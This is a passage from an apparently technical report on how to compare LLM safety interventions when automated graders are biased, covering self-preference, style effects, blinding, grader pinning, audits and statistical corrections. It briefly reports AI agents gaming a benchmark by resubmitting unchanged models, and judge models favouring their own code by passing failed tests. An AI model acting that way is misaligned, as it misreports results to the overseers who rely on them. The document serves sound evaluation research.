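In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to judge outputs against yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. Because the program supplied the right answer, any favouritism would show up as an error. On a set of programming problems, eight of the twelve judges were significantly more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own than when it came from an unrelated model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the tests, so its ratio compares small error rates and is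 less alarming than it looks.

On HealthBench, where the criteria for medical answers are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points relative to a panel of judges. Criteria that penalise bad content were more vulnerable to this bias than those that reward good content, and most criteria in safety rubrics penalise bad content.

Direct evidence from safety grading is less worrying. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared the failure rates each judge gave different model families and found no strong sign of favouritism. *MHSafeEval* (2026), on mental-health conversations, found none either, but its test was weak. It compared how often two judges agreed on each family's replies, and agreement rates do not show which judge was more lenient.

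When all conditions start from the same base model, a judge's preference for that model's family should largely cancel out between conditions, unless the intervention makes the replies resemble the judge's own writing. This could easily happen if the safety training used examples written by the judge model. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured models trained on data that the judges had generated or curated.

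Hiding model names from the judge does little to stop it from favouring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answers, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

### What newer judges and panels change

The judges in the 2025 studies, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, are now old, and at least one of their faults may be smaller in newer judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that swapping the order of two replies could shift a win rate by up to 29 points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on general answer quality and found almost no effect of order. GPT-4o was in both studies, and order moved its win rates by 15 points in the earlier one, so the different task may explain part of the change.

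Formatting swayed all five graders more than order or length did. Four of them preferred answers with headings and bullet points 73% to 97% of the time, even though the content was the same. Two people who read the same pairs preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time on average.

Newer judges can also be better at following a rubric. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, and GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often than when it repeated the task unchanged. Switching to a more lenient policy changed 59.0% of the verdicts, always from unsafe to safe. These results are encouraging, but the experiment didn't test how restyling a reply would affect the judge's verdicts.

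A panel of judges is a common remedy, and it helps most when the members' biases oppose each other. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's best panel had three judges, two of which favoured opposite positions in a pair. It was more robust than the other panels they tried but was still sensitive to apologies and order. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote across five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

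Panels fail when their members make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a panel of three language models with a separate judge that made 84 confident errors. The panel gave the same wrong answer in 73 of those cases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, averaging several judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings. Adding judges is worthwhile if the budget allows, but it doesn't replace testing the panel on the conditions being compared.

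### Error rates by condition

The most direct test is to draw a random audit sample from each condition, have people label it, and count the grader's mistakes in each sample. For each condition, the net error is the number of false alarms minus the number of missed failures, divided by the sample size. The difference between two conditions' net errors is how much the grader has distorted the measured effect.

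For example, an audit of 200 outputs per condition might find:

| | False alarms | Missed failures | Grader's accuracy | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 6 | 92% | +2 points |
| Treated | 4 | 12 | 92% | −4 points |

The grader has exaggerated the drop in failures by 6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 11.5. If the measured drop was 10 points, the team should stop, because the audit is consistent with a real effect of zero. If the measured drop was 30 points, the team could still conclude that the intervention helps, but would need to adjust the size of the effect. Both calculations leave out the sampling noise in the measured effect, which widens the range further.

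If a grader has the same error rates in every condition, its errors can only shrink the measured effect. A clearly exaggerated effect therefore means that the rates differ between conditions, while a shrunken one may come from ordinary inaccuracy.

The sample used to check the grader has to be random. Crayton also audited a set of deliberately difficult replies. In the condition that only asked the model to reconsider, 67% of the pipeline's flags were correct in that set, compared with 96% in the balanced sample. Difficult cases are useful for showing how a grader fails, but they give the wrong error rates for the experiment as a whole.

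The audit also has to be large enough. Crayton estimates that distinguishing false positive rates of about 20% and 30% takes about 292 acceptable outputs per condition. If a small audit finds no significant difference, that is only weak evidence that the grader treats the conditions alike. Labelling both conditions' replies to the same prompts usually estimates the intervention's effect more precisely. Crayton also recommends deciding how much distortion is tolerable before looking at the results.

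### A style-only condition

An audit may reveal a distortion without showing its cause. A team can isolate the part that comes from style by creating an extra condition with the treated model's style and the baseline model's safety.

The team first measures how the intervention changed the replies, such as their average length and how many begin with an apology or use bulleted lists. It then takes a set of baseline replies containing both failures and acceptable outputs and rewrites them to match those changes. People label both versions without knowing which is which, and the grader scores both. Since people's labels should be the same for both versions, any change in the reported failure rate comes from the grader.

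Fixed additions like those in *Style Over Substance* take less work and keep the original text intact. They are also cruder, since real safety training changes the whole reply and an added sentence may change what the reply asserts. Full rewriting is more realistic but depends on the human check. Another option is to instruct the baseline model to answer in the treated model's tone, but the instruction may also change its behaviour, so the new replies need their own safety labels.

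The grader should score some unchanged replies several times, to show how often its verdicts differ when the reply is the same. In *Style Over Substance*, DeepSeek's judge model gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of unchanged replies. No added sentence changed as large a share of its verdicts, so the apparent effects of style on this judge could all have been noise.

If restyling changes the reported failure rate by more than the agreed tolerance, and by more than repeat scoring can explain, the team should stop the comparison. The HarmBench classifier's results shifted by 16 points between originals and stories, so its reaction to style could account for all of a 10-point improvement from an intervention that encouraged storytelling. After stopping, the team can try a rubric that focuses on content, repeat the test, and rescore every condition if the new rubric passes.

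If the labellers disagree about whether the rewritten replies are equally harmful, the style-only condition has failed, and the team should fix it before drawing any conclusion about the grader.

### Rewriting everything into one neutral style

A team can try to remove the effect of style by having a model rewrite all outputs in the same plain style before grading. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the answers of pairs of models in a shared style. This lowered a measure of self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 8.4% to 5.9% for a Qwen model. Some bias remained, probably because the judges were also reacting to content.

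Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that rewriting answers more heavily to hide who wrote them can increase a judge's preference for its own. They looked at cases in which a judge had answered a reading question wrongly and a competitor had answered it correctly. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it. But when the judge model paraphrased the competitor's answer, so that both answers would look like the judge's own work, self-preference rose. With the difference in style gone, the judges seem to have chosen based on which answer they agreed with.

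The rewriting model should therefore be neither the judge nor one of the models under test. It should also rewrite every output, including those that already look neutral.

In a safety experiment, rewriting may also remove the failure. The rewriting model may refuse to handle harmful text, leave out a dangerous detail or add a warning. It may also turn an incoherent reply into a useful one, creating a failure the original model never produced. If these changes are more common in one condition, rewriting introduces the kind of bias it was supposed to remove.

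People should give safety labels to both the original and rewritten versions of a random sample of outputs from each condition. The team should discard the scores for the rewritten outputs if the labels change more often in one condition than in the other, or if the rewriting model refuses to rewrite many outputs. The rewriting by Eiras and colleagues left almost every human label unchanged, so this standard can be met, at least for short replies.

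When the labels still hold after rewriting, the grader should score both the original and the rewritten outputs. An effect of similar size on both is unlikely to come from style. If the effect largely disappears after rewriting, the team should not report the original figure as an effect on safety.

### Outcomes that should not change

The idea of a negative control, from epidemiology, also works for graders. A negative control is an outcome that a treatment should not affect. If the treated group differs on it anyway, something is wrong with the comparison.

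The easiest check is to send both models several hundred harmless questions, about cooking or geography for example, and score the answers with the safety judge. Almost none of the answers should be real failures, so nearly every flag is a false alarm. If the judge flags 1% of the baseline answers and 6% of the treated ones, its false positive rate on this kind of text differs by about 5 points between the two models. If people confirm that the flagged answers are harmless and the gap could explain a meaningful part of the main result, a team should stop the comparison.

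Many teams already have outputs they could use to estimate a safety judge's false positive rate. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* used 50 harmless prompts to check whether its alterations caused needless refusals or incoherent answers, and a safety judge could score such replies too. Fifty is too few, though, because a judge that flags none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 6%. If it flags none of 300, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

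A second version of the check uses a type of failure that the intervention should not affect. If a filter blocks only requests about weapons, the rate of copyright violations should stay the same. A change in that rate could mean that style is affecting the judge's scores, but interventions sometimes have wider effects than their designers intended. People should therefore read and label a sample of the copyright replies before the team attributes the change to the judge. If their labels show no change but the judge's scores do, the team should stop the main comparison too.

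Harmless requests reveal only false alarms. A judge that misses failures that are worded apologetically would still pass this test, because answers to harmless requests contain no failures. The audit sample and the style-only condition have to test for missed failures, so both should include plenty of real failures.

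## Designing a comparison that keeps every condition on one scale

A grader that passes these checks can still give misleading results if the team runs the comparison carelessly. The provider may update the judge halfway through, the person who settles unclear cases may know which outputs came from the new defence, or the team may choose between two graders after seeing both results. The six steps below guard against these problems, and most take little extra work if the team plans them before generating any outputs.

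### Save every raw output

For each output, the team should save the full request (including any system prompt or attack text), the complete reply, the model version, the sampling settings and the time. It should also save each grader's full response and the verdict extracted from it. The condition labels should be kept in a separate file so that graders never need to see them.

A team that saves its outputs, not just the percentages, can rescore everything if it finds a fault in its grader, without having to generate the outputs again. Ten thousand replies of 400 words take up about 25 megabytes, so storing them costs almost nothing, but generating them can take a lot of compute. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that GCG, the attack that adds a machine-optimised string to a request, runs the attacked model forward 256,000 times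 per request at its default settings. It then needs only one reply and one verdict, and rescoring the saved reply takes one more verdict.

A baseline copied from an earlier paper is usable only if its outputs are available to rescore. Otherwise the team has to regenerate those outputs, which is often the most expensive part of the design.

### Score every condition with one pinned grader

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) to always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for everything they compare. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial safety testing, but the reasoning applies equally to both. Its design principles come from a draft by NIST, the US standards agency, which invited comments on the draft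 until March 31, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. For more detail on rubrics, the guide refers readers to work by the UK AI Security Institute.

The guide is more flexible about how evaluators produce the outputs. A team that wants to know the most a model can do may need a different prompt for each model. A fair safety test may likewise need a different attack for each condition, with the same attack budget and grader throughout. For example, Beyer and colleagues describe a defended model, R2D2, that resisted attacks similar to the one used in its training but remained vulnerable to a different type.

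Pinning a grader means fixing its exact version, prompt and settings, and the code that reads its answers. The version needs particular care because some model names are aliases that providers may later point to a different model.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models scored the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, so switching between these judges would move the average score by 219 points. Their correlations with the human marks were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53. Correlation doesn't change if a judge takes the same number of points off every essay, so it can't show that one judge is a safe substitute for another.

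Replacing a judge with a newer model from the same company also changed the scores:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched its essay grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would have appeared 133 points worse, or 13% of the scale. These results show that an upgrade can shift scores in either direction by more than many interventions do. They come from essays scored through a single hosting service, so they don't predict how far a safety judge's failure rate would move.

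Judge settings matter too, although less in this study. Each judge normally ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to its answers. Depending on the judge, that randomness accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores of the same essay. Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more repeatable, and it moved no judge's average by more than 9 points.

To catch changes the provider doesn't announce, the team should rescore a fixed set of anchor outputs at the start of scoring, partway through and at the end. *LLM Judges as Raters* used 12 essays for this. In a later analysis, scoring 20 essays with both the old and new versions detected four of the five shifts in the table at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays.

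A safety team that records yes-or-no verdicts will usually need more anchors than that, because a verdict carries less information than a mark out of 1,000. Suppose an update makes the judge pass 5% of the anchors it used to flag and changes nothing else. Since all the changes go in one direction, a standard sign test needs at least six of them to reach significance at the 5% level. The chance of getting at least six is close to zero with 20 previously flagged anchors, 38% with 100 and 94% with 200. Choosing borderline outputs as anchors makes a change easier to detect, but also makes it look larger than it is across the whole experiment.

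If scores on the anchors shift, the team should rescore every condition with a single version of the judge. It can avoid most of this risk by running an open-weight judge on its own machines, but it must then pay for the hardware and may have to accept a weaker judge.

### Mix the conditions in random order

Teams often score all the baseline outputs before the treated ones. If the judge changes between the two batches, the resulting shift in scores looks like an effect of the intervention. Shuffling all the outputs together before scoring, which takes one line of code, spreads the shift across both conditions.

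For example, suppose two conditions have 1,000 outputs each, and the judge starts flagging 6 percentage points more outputs halfway through scoring. Scoring all of one condition before the other creates a false effect of 6 points. In a random order, the share of outputs scored after the change typically differs between the conditions by only about 2 points, so the false effect is around 0.1 points. Scoring both conditions' replies to each request back to back, in random order within each pair, makes those shares almost equal.

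Each output should go to the judge in a separate call. If several outputs share a call, the judge may compare them, and its verdict on one may depend on which others are included. The team should also mix the conditions when it generates the outputs, since the provider may update the tested model too.

A shuffled comparison still needs anchors. If the old and new versions of the judge would measure different effects, shuffling gives a blend of the two, which is hard to interpret or repeat.

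### Hide which condition an output came from

Medical researchers have studied what happens when assessors know which patients received a treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. Most outcomes involved judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

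The comparison used odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio is the treated patients' odds divided by the control patients' odds. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), which made treatments look better. If blinded assessors judge that half the control patients and a third of the treated patients failed, the odds ratio is 0.50. Unblinded assessors who exaggerated by the average amount would get 0.32, as if only 24% of the treated patients had failed.

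This bias would be easy to miss in an ordinary agreement check. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial was enough to remove the difference between their estimated effects. The unblinded assessors' error differed between conditions. They reported 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups.

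A later and much larger study, MetaBLIND, found no such bias on average. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), and it did not clearly vary with how subjective the outcome was.

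Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessments of largely the same patients, so other differences between trials couldn't distort the result. But few trials use two sets of assessors, and those that do may be unusual. MetaBLIND covered more trials, but it compared blinded trials with unblinded ones, which may differ in other ways. For example, loosely controlled trials may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would hide some of the exaggeration by unblinded assessors.

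Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed comparisons both within and between trials. The within-trial comparisons gave a pooled ratio of 0.86 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.92), which they rated moderately certain. The only adjusted estimate from between-trial comparisons was 1.04, which they rated very uncertain. Unblinded assessors therefore probably exaggerate benefits, though by less than the 2012 average suggests. Moustgaard and colleagues also recommend keeping blinding as a safeguard, despite their result.

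Only part of this evidence carries over to automated graders. Hopes for a treatment can't bias a rule check, and if the check reads only the reply, it is already blind to the condition. A model judge has no professional stake in the result, but anything in its prompt can affect its score, including a label such as "safety-trained model". The medical evidence applies most directly to the people who label audit samples, settle unclear cases and decide which outputs to exclude.

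With a model judge, a team can also easily score the same outputs with and without the condition label and see whether the measured effect changes, a comparison that is rare in medicine. This is useful for checking old results where the judge was given the labels. In a new experiment, it is simpler to leave the labels out.

The team blinds the graders by giving each output a random identifier and removing model names, file names and any instructions that appear in only one condition. The outputs themselves can still reveal the condition. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials where this had clearly happened, such as when X-rays showed ceramic material from the experimental treatment. A defence that always refuses with the same sentence also reveals its condition, and removing the sentence would change the output being graded.

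The team can test the blinding by asking its human labellers to guess the condition of each output. If two conditions are equally common and the labellers guess correctly well over 50% of the time, they can often tell the conditions apart. The team should then report this and give more weight to its style-only condition.

### Add a second grader of a different kind

Researchers can't tell from a single grader's scores whether its errors differ between conditions. A second grader that works differently, such as a trained classifier alongside a model judge, can expose some of these errors. It should score every output in every condition, not just the difficult outputs.

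Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used graders, the HarmBench classifier and a small model trained for StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 replies. The graders' results differed by up to 25% on particular attacks and up to 24% across models. The size of the gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that a grader will treat conditions alike. Many intervention studies compare conditions of this kind, applying several types of safety training to one base model.

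One recommendation is to report results from several common graders and publish the exact set-up of each. This adds relatively little computation because grading usually takes much less than running an attack or training a defence. A team that uses two graders should report their results separately, since an average would hide the disagreement that the second grader was added to reveal.

The two measured effects can differ in size, as in the earlier worked example, but clear effects in opposite directions mean at least one grader is unsuitable for the comparison.

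Repeated calls to one judge can't replace a second grader. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of the twelve judges gave reasonably consistent scores with a single call, and the other three needed two. Averaging more calls made the scores steadier but didn't bring them closer to the human marks.

Both graders may still make the same mistakes, so people need to label some outputs too. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to find a badly broken grader, but not to support a claim about a small effect. If the grader gets 8% of outputs wrong and people label 100 from each condition, the estimate of how much the grader's mistakes distort the effect has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points.

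### Decide in advance which grader counts

Using two graders gives a team two chances to find the result it wants. If each grader has a 5% chance of showing a false effect and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one shows a false effect is almost 10%. The team should therefore name one deciding grader before scoring. A sensible choice is the grader that best matches human labels on pilot outputs from every condition.

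The plan should also state what happens when the graders disagree. The following rules are one reasonable choice:

| Deciding grader | Second grader | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear improvement | Clear improvement | Report an improvement and give both sizes |
| Clear improvement | No clear change | Report the result as unconfirmed until people have labelled a larger random sample from each condition |
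| Clear improvement | Clear deterioration | Make no claim until human labels settle the direction |
| No clear change | Any result | Report that the experiment did not demonstrate an effect |

The plan should also define "clear", for example as a 95% interval that excludes zero. It should state the smallest effect that would matter in practice, because a large experiment can give a clear result for a trivial change.

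Even a careful plan can be ambiguous. *LLM Judges as Raters* planned in advance to test whether the best judge could match the accuracy of a second trained human, but the plan did not specify how many of the four sets of English essays the judge needed to pass. The judge passed on one and failed on three. The paper disclosed both readings of the plan and adopted the stricter one, under which the claim failed.

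The plan should also fix the number of runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop safety-training methods and compete for high benchmark scores. They flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Well-meaning human researchers can do the same by repeating only the runs that look wrong. A fair rule allows retries only for technical errors and applies to every condition.

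Choosing the best of many versions of an intervention can inflate its score. Chen and colleagues note that their agents' best score for each failure was the highest of roughly 150 noisy results, and was therefore probably too high. A team that selects a winner this way should generate new outputs for the final comparison. In *NoeVera*, a study of a research assistant, Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) similarly froze every system before opening the 48 tasks reserved for the final test. They also separated the tests they had planned as confirmation from their exploratory comparisons.

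### Experiments with several outcomes

An intervention may aim to reduce jailbreaks, deception and privacy violations at once, with a different grader for each outcome. As with separate benchmarks, the team should compare the conditions on each outcome separately. Averaging the raw scores would mix the graders' standards and could hide an outcome that got worse.

Chen and colleagues rescale each benchmark before combining it with others. They calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training closes:

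fraction closed = (new score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score).

They then take the geometric mean of the three to five benchmarks for each type of failure, multiplying the fractions and taking the corresponding root. If training closes 60%, 30% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 26%, compared with an ordinary average of 33%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't win by improving only the easiest benchmark.

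Rescaling puts the benchmarks in the same units, but it doesn't remove differences between their graders. In the earlier worked example, the judge has a false positive rate of 10%, and the measured baseline failure rate is 34%. Even if an intervention removed every real failure, the measured rate would still be 10%, so the intervention could close at most 71% of the measured gap. For the rule, with a false positive rate of 30% and a baseline of 50.4%, the maximum is 40%. An intervention that closes 40% of the gap could therefore have removed every real failure on one benchmark but only some of them on another.

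For larger models, Chen and colleagues combined ten kinds of failure into one score. The untrained models already did well on most of them, so a plain geometric mean of the improvements would often have been zero. Chen and colleagues instead took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share of the ten that improved. If two improve, by 40% and 10% of their gaps, the geometric mean is 20% and the final score is 4%.

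This formula discourages narrow improvements, but it summarizes an intervention's effect poorly. If one of the ten failures improves by 40% and the others don't change, the score is 4%. If a second failure also improves, by just 0.1%, the score falls to 0.4%, because the tiny gain enters the geometric mean. The formula also treats a failure that got worse like one that didn't change, so when the researchers used it on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that made one of the failures significantly worse.

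A report should give each outcome its own row, with both conditions scored by the same grader, and present any combined score only as a supplement. If the outcomes matter equally, a count of how many clearly improved and how many clearly worsened is often more useful than a combined score.

When one judge scores several outcomes, it should score each in a separate call. Otherwise its general impression of a reply may influence all the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this on six cheaper judges. It measured how strongly their scores for different writing skills correlated after accounting for the essays' quality. Separate calls cut the median of this correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. This takes one call per outcome instead of one per reply.

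### A one-page protocol

The costs below are for one outcome and two conditions with 1,000 outputs each.

| Step | What to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Freeze the rubric, deciding grader, number of runs, smallest effect that matters and rules for disagreement. | Planning time and a small pilot |
| 2. Generate | Send the same set of requests to both conditions in mixed order. If attacks adapt to each model, give them equal budgets. Save everything. | 2,000 outputs, including a new baseline if the old outputs are unavailable |
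| 3. Blind | Replace condition labels with random identifiers and keep the key in a separate file. | A short script |
| 4. Set anchors | Choose 200 saved outputs that the judge flags, many of them borderline. Score them before, during and after the main run. | 600 verdicts |
| 5. Score | Shuffle the outputs and score each in its own call with the pinned grader. If the anchors shift, rescore everything with one version. | 2,000 verdicts |
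| 6. Cross-check | Score every output with a second grader of a different kind. | 2,000 verdicts |
| 7. Audit | Have two people separately label 200 random outputs from each condition without seeing the key or any grader's verdict. | 800 readings, or about 13 hours at one per minute |
| 8. Decide | Open the key and apply the rules from step 1. If the audit shows that the deciding grader distorts the effect by more than the team can tolerate, make no claim from its scores alone. | Analysis time |
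| 9. Report | Publish both graders' results, the audit, the anchor scores, the exact prompts and versions, and every departure from the plan. Release the outputs where it is safe to do so. | Writing time |

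## Repairing a comparison already scored by different graders

Teams often don't notice that they used a second grader until the scoring is finished and a reviewer asks where each number came from. If they saved the outputs, they can score them again, and if they have people to label outputs, they can correct the old scores. If they have only two published percentages, they have to limit what they claim.

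### Rescoring the saved outputs

If the outputs of both conditions are still available, the team should score all of them with one grader. In the worked example, the judge gave the baseline a failure rate of 34.0% and the rule gave the treated outputs 43.6%, although real failures had fallen from 30% to 20%. Scoring the treated outputs with the judge as well gives 26.0%, which changes the measured effect from +9.6 points to −8.0. With 1,000 outputs per condition, this takes 1,000 new verdicts, or 2,000 if the judge may have changed since it scored the baseline.

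A baseline copied from an earlier paper usually comes without the outputs that were graded. The team can still run that paper's grader on the team's new outputs, provided it can get exactly the same grader. This is easy for a phrase list but often impossible for a hosted judge that the provider has withdrawn. The earlier paper must also have used the same requests and the same number of replies per request. Using the same grader for both conditions is better than using different ones, even if that grader is poor.

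As in a new experiment, the team should choose the grader before it sees any new scores. It should also publish the old result next to the new one.

### Linking two graders through a bridge sample

If one grader can score only a few more outputs, because it is expensive or its provider is about to retire it, the team can have both graders score the same small set of outputs, called a bridge sample. The team can then use the difference between the two graders' scores on that sample to convert one set of scores to the other grader's scale.

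The idea comes from educational testing. Suppose two classes take different exams, and the first class averages 60% while the second averages 70%. Either the second class is stronger or its exam was easier. If the exams share 20 questions and the classes do equally well on those, the classes are probably about equally able, and the second exam was about 10 points easier. Outputs that both graders have scored serve the same purpose as the shared questions.

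*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists several designs for collecting such data. In one, a single group takes both tests, which corresponds to a bridge sample. In another, two random samples from the same population take one test each. NAEP, the American school assessment, randomly assigned students to devices in 2024, when it moved from tablets to Chromebooks. It gave just over half of its grade 8 science students the old device so that it could continue the trend from their scores alone if the link failed. Donoghue and Xu describe a similar study for grade 12 in *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading*.

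In the worked example, suppose both graders score 200 random treated outputs. On average, the rule flags about 87 and the judge 52, a gap of 17.6 percentage points. Subtracting this gap from the rule's treated rate of 43.6% gives 26.0%, the treated rate on the judge's scale. The judge's baseline rate is 34.0%, so the effect is −8.0 points. The bridge sample can also come from the baseline, where the gap is 16.4 points. Adding that gap to the judge's 34.0% gives a baseline rate of 50.4% on the rule's scale and an effect of −6.8 points.

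A bridge sample from another experiment can give the wrong answer. These two graders disagree mostly on acceptable outputs, so the gap between them shrinks as failures become more common. On a set of old jailbreaks in which 80% of outputs fail, the gap is only 10.4 points. Using that gap here would put the effect at −0.8.

Bridging is also less precise than rescoring. If the two graders make their errors independently, the bridged effect has a standard error of about 3.8 points with 1,000 outputs per condition, compared with 2.0 after full rescoring. The team would do better to ignore the rule's scores and compare the judge's verdicts on the 200 treated outputs with its baseline rate, which gives a standard error of 3.4. A simple bridge like this is worth using only when the graders agree on most individual outputs.

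Converting one grader's scores to another's scale can correct the average and still get individual outputs wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, on weak and strong proposals alike. The new Gemma model was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score as the old one, though it wrote a different justification for each. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation across proposals in the gap between the two scores.

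The Gemma pattern can bias a comparison of interventions. Suppose the old version scores the baseline, the new version scores the treated outputs, and the team fits the link on the baseline. If the baseline outputs are mostly weak, the link adds points to offset the new version's strictness on weak outputs. But if the intervention has improved the outputs, the new version already scores them leniently, and the extra points make the intervention look better than it is.

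Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 verdicts before a team trusts a new judge. If the judge no longer separates good items from bad, the team should drop it. If the order of items has changed by more than repeat scoring can explain, the team should rescore everything. It should convert scores only if neither has happened. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data. Conversion is also imperfect even when the check recommends it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, and conversion lowered this only to 19%.

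A link may not carry over to other material either. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, judges' severity relative to human markers changed by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations from the Portuguese essays to the English ones, depending on the judge. Exam boards have a related problem when two groups sit different tests that share only some questions. One common method assumes that students with the same score on the shared questions would do equally well on the rest, whichever group they belong to. Another assumes that the conversion between scores on the shared questions and scores on each full test is the same in both groups. Holland, von Davier and colleagues (2006), in *Testing the Untestable Assumptions of the Chain and Poststratification Equating Methods*, note that these assumptions are untestable, so it is hard to say which method, if either, is more correct.

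Graders that scored no outputs in common are even harder to link. NAEP can link two tests without shared questions because it gives them to two random samples of the same population, so any difference in average score must come from the tests. Baseline and treated outputs are not random samples of one population, so linking their graders this way would assume that the intervention had no effect, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

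No conversion is necessary if the judge changed halfway through a shuffled run. Each condition then has a random set of outputs scored before the change and another scored after it, so the team can compare the conditions within each period.

### Correcting each condition with human labels

Rescoring and linking put both conditions on one grader's scale, but that grader still makes mistakes. If people can label a random sample from each condition, the team can estimate the real failure rates.

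One common correction is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the equation for the reported rate backwards:

real rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The judge that scored the baseline has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, so the corrected baseline rate is (34.0% − 10%) / 0.80 = 30%. The rule that scored the treated outputs has a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.30, so the corrected treated rate is (43.6% − 30%) / 0.68 = 20%. The corrected effect is −10 points, which matches the true value.

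In practice the team has to estimate both error rates, and its interval should account for that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. The usual 95% intervals, which treat the judge as perfect, almost never contained the true accuracy, while intervals built from the corrected estimate contained it about 95% of the time. The formula can also give an impossible result, such as a corrected rate of −4% when the rule's rate for a condition is 27%. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, but if the rate is clearly negative, the team should also suspect its estimate of the FPR.

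The second correction doesn't need the error rates at all. It uses the labelled sample to measure how far the grader's rate is from the human rate, and adds that difference to the grader's rate on all the outputs:

real rate = grader's rate on all outputs + (human rate − grader's rate, both on the labelled sample).

Suppose people label 200 outputs per condition. In the baseline sample, they find 60 failures and the judge flagged 68, so the correction is −4.0 points, which lowers the estimated failure rate from 34.0% to 30.0%. In the treated sample, they find 40 failures and the rule flagged about 87, so the correction is −23.6 points, which lowers the estimate from 43.6% to 20.0%. Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that it is identical to a survey-sampling method from 1976.

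### Why one pooled correction fails

Pooling the labels from both conditions gives a larger sample, but a single correction calculated from it shifts both scores equally and leaves the effect unchanged. In the example, the average of −4.0 and −23.6 is −13.8. Applying that to both conditions gives 20.2% at baseline and 29.8% after treatment, so the effect is still +9.6.

Mozer proves that this always happens. Write δ0 and δ1 for the average difference between the human label and the grader's verdict in the baseline and treated conditions. The pooled correction adds the same number to both rates, so it cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. What remains is

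expected measured effect = true effect + δ0 − δ1.

Here δ0 − δ1 is −4.0 + 23.6 = 19.6 points, which turns −10 into +9.6. The formula doesn't include the number of labels, so labelling ten times as many outputs would make the estimate of the pooled correction more precise but wouldn't reduce the bias.

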